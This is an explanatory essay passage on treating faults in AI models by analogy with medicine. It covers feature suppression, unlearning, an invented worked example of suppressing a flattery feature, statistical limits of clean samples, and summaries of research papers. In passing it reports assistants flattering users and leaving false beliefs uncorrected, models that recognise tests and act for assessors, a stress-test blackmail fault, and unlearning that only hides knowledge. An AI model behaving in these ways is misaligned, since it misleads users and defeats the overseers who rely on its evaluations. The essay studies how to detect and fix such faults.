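Each kind of fix can lapse in a different way. Steering offers no protection once a company has published the weights, because anyone can then run the model without it. Training can seem more permanent than it is. Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which matters a great deal to a developer who relies on the knowledge being gone.

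The harm done by waiting for a fuller fix is often the best argument for suppression, but it can become an excuse never to do more. American drug regulators face the same problem when they approve a drug early on the basis of a surrogate. *SurroPilot* (2026), a paper on evaluating surrogates, reports that in draft guidance from 2023 to 2025, the FDA expects trials to confirm a real benefit to be underway when it grants such an approval. Developers could similarly require that work on fixing the underlying cause begin before they release the suppression, while people are still complaining.

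### A flattery feature in a deployed assistant

Suppose a company's assistant praises almost everything users show it. The company's researchers find a feature that is active when the assistant flatters someone, and they try subtracting it. They test the result on questions they did not use to find the feature. As a control, they also suppress an unrelated feature by the same amount. The numbers in this example are invented.

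| Outcome | No suppression | Flattery feature suppressed | Unrelated feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise that reviewers think the work doesn't deserve | 40% | 8% | 39% |
| Users' mistaken beliefs left uncorrected | 24% | 15% | 24% |
| Answers to grieving users that reviewers find cold | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The praise itself is a minor harm, but the assistant also lets people go on believing false things, which is more serious. Suppression removes four-fifths of the undeserved praise but fewer than two-fifths of the uncorrected mistakes. The feature therefore causes part of the serious harm, and something else, perhaps a reward based on users' ratings, causes the rest. A company that measured only praise would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

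Suppressing an unrelated feature has almost no effect, so the improvement probably doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. The colder answers to grieving users are a real side effect, and the company knows about them only because it tested for them. The company could try suppressing the feature only when its reading is unusually high, then repeat all four measurements with new questions.

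Complaints will probably fall after the release, since users notice praise most easily. Complaints were already a poor guide to how often the assistant leaves users' mistakes uncorrected, and they will now be a worse one. The company needs to keep testing whether the assistant corrects people, and to record how active the feature is before subtracting it.

It also has to plan for the possibility that an engineer will move the assistant to new software and leave out the steering. Running the same 30 prompts after every update would usually catch this, because undeserved praise would appear in about 12 answers instead of two or three.

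Suppose retraining would take 90 days. Each day, 10,000 users tell the assistant about a mistaken belief that could lead to a bad decision, and 500 write to it about grief. Compared with waiting, suppression would change the totals by:

- mistakes left uncorrected: 10,000 × 9% × 90 = 81,000 fewer
- cold answers to grieving users: 500 × 7% × 90 = 3,150 more

These harms differ in kind, so the numbers alone aren't enough to decide. But the numerical difference is large enough that suppressing the feature now seems right, especially if the conditional version is less cold. Suppression is adequate only as a stopgap, because 15% of mistakes still go uncorrected. If that figure had fallen only from 24% to 23%, the assistant would be less irritating but would mislead people about as often as before.

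### What 3,000 clean conversations show

Now suppose the company worries about something rarer, such as the assistant encouraging a suicidal user. It reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from after the release and finds no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

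p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an assistant that has ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 harmful ones. Dividing three by the number of conversations gives the same limit, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean conversations.

This limit holds only if reviewers recognize every harmful answer. If they miss half, it doubles to about 1 in 500. The sample also provides little evidence about unusual users. If one conversation in 500 involves someone who is suicidal, the sample contains only about six such conversations. Even if all six answers are good, the model could still be giving harmful answers to up to 39% of suicidal users.

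A clean sample doesn't show that the suppression did anything, either. If the assistant gave harmful answers in 1 of every 2,000 conversations before the change, a sample of 3,000 would have contained none 22% of the time even without a fix. The company would learn more by collecting several hundred difficult conversations and replaying them with and without suppression. This test can show whether suppression reduces harmful answers where they are most likely, though not how common they are in ordinary use.

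### Where models are unlike patients

Developers can replay conversations because they can copy a model. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) points out that researchers can treat one copy and leave an identical one untreated, so they might evaluate treatments more rigorously than doctors can.

The flattery example shows what they would gain. Out of 1,000 mistaken beliefs, the assistant left 240 uncorrected without suppression and 150 with it. If these were patients in two groups of a trial, researchers would know only that the second group had 90 fewer bad outcomes. Suppression might have made no answer worse, or it might have made as many as 150 worse while improving 240. This is why Ma and colleagues could only put limits on how many people a treatment harms while their markers look good. A developer can give both copies of the model the same 1,000 prompts and find that, say, 110 answers improved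 and 20 got worse, then read those 20. Since a model's answers vary by chance, each prompt needs several runs.

Developers can also randomly assign each request to run with or without suppression, and get results within days. When they can measure the harmful behavior directly in that time, they have much less reason to rely on a surrogate than medical researchers do.

But researchers can't copy the person using a model as they can the model itself. If an assistant encourages someone to quit a job, they can compare two versions of its advice, but they can't observe how both would affect the same person. They still need randomized comparisons among real users to learn how people are affected. Where harm builds up over a long conversation, they should also assign each whole conversation or user to one version, because switching the treatment on and off between messages would blur the difference.

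In medicine, the person who takes a drug usually gets both its benefits and its side effects, and can decide whether the drug is worth taking. With a language model, the benefits and harms often go to different people. The user who is tired of flattery is probably not the grieving user who gets a colder answer. The comparison with levodopa is therefore less reassuring, because no single person has weighed the harms against the benefits and accepted them.

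If later training rewards a behavior while steering suppresses one feature behind it, the model may learn to produce the behavior in another way. This is more like drug resistance in HIV than like heart disease, where the scar does not adapt to treatment. A developer can reduce this risk by training without the suppression, then turning it on and testing it again.

Doctors prescribe a new drug to one patient at a time, while a company can change an assistant for every user on the same day. Patients also differ, so a drug that harms some often won't harm others. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and someone who finds a way around a suppressed feature can use it on all of them. The company can at least withdraw a bad fix within hours. It should still release the change to a small, randomly chosen share of users first, which limits the damage and leaves the other users as a control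 group.

### Attempts to build a medicine for AI

Jeong's *Model Medicine* aims to go well beyond an analogy between medicine and AI. It sets out 15 branches of a new discipline, from model anatomy to model epidemiology, and describes the two fields as having the same structure, since in both, people must maintain a complex system without seeing most of what happens inside it. Jeong classifies treatments by where they act. Changing a prompt is the least invasive. Editing a few weights resembles a targeted drug, retraining the whole model resembles chemotherapy, and changing its architecture resembles surgery.

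Jeong sorts faults into three levels, which would be useful to any developer. A fault that appears only in a stress test, as the blackmail did, is a vulnerability. One that appears in limited deployment is a provisional disorder, and one that causes harm in unrestricted use is a confirmed disorder. Jeong adopted these levels after diagnosing the model Mistral 7B with a disorder because it did very badly in some simulated conditions, then withdrawing the diagnosis because nobody had seen the problem in real use.

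An experiment by Jeong also supports testing more than the intended result. Jeong compared models from three families before and after training them to follow instructions. All three trained models answered a factual question correctly, so checking only the answers would have shown no difference. But when Jeong disturbed the models' internal activity, it became clear that training had made the answer more fragile in one model, more robust in another, and neither in the third.

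The rest of the framework is much less developed. Jeong describes the part about treatment as "entirely theoretical" and has completed the full diagnostic process for only one model. The scanning tool works on models of up to about 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Jeong also lists the limits of the biological analogy as an open question. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two fields share a structure, since a developer needs to know where they differ and can't tell from a fault's medical name which treatment will work.

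Two papers by a psychiatrist at Kyoto University apply another medical concept, iatrogenesis, or harm caused by treatment. The idea came from treating sex offenders, some of whom learn to express remorse and describe their risks fluently without changing how they behave. Sex offender treatment is a closer analogy than heart disease for a model that recognizes tests, because an offender, unlike an artery, can put on an act for an assessor.

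*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 1,584 simulations in which groups of AI agents talked to one another. In one study, Fukui varied how many agents in a group of ten received safety instructions. As that number increased, a composite score of unhealthy group behavior fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by about 0.8 in Japanese. Across 16 languages, eight showed the expected benefit, and the other eight showed no effect or got worse. In another study, instructions intended to make agents think more independently backfired, and the agents that received them became the main source of the problem.

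This is a good reason to test safety measures in more than one language, but it is weaker evidence about treatment in the medical sense. Fukui changed the agents' prompts, not their training, and the Japanese reversal did not hold across all three model families in a later study. The composite score is also a marker. It comes from conversations between simulated characters, so it does not directly measure harm to a person.

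In the companion paper, which has the same main title, Fukui (2026) makes the stronger claim that harm is part of what alignment is, not a side effect of it. In one set of simulations, groups of agents usually did worse with a hidden content filter than with an identical one they could see. Fukui writes that in such cases "the treatment silences the symptom report", which is a good description of masking.

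But some combinations of model and language showed the reverse pattern. Fukui acknowledges that AI agents lack motives, continuity over time and bodies that suffer consequences. The first paper's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment is inherently harmful, since in English the safety instructions reduced unhealthy group behavior in all three model families.
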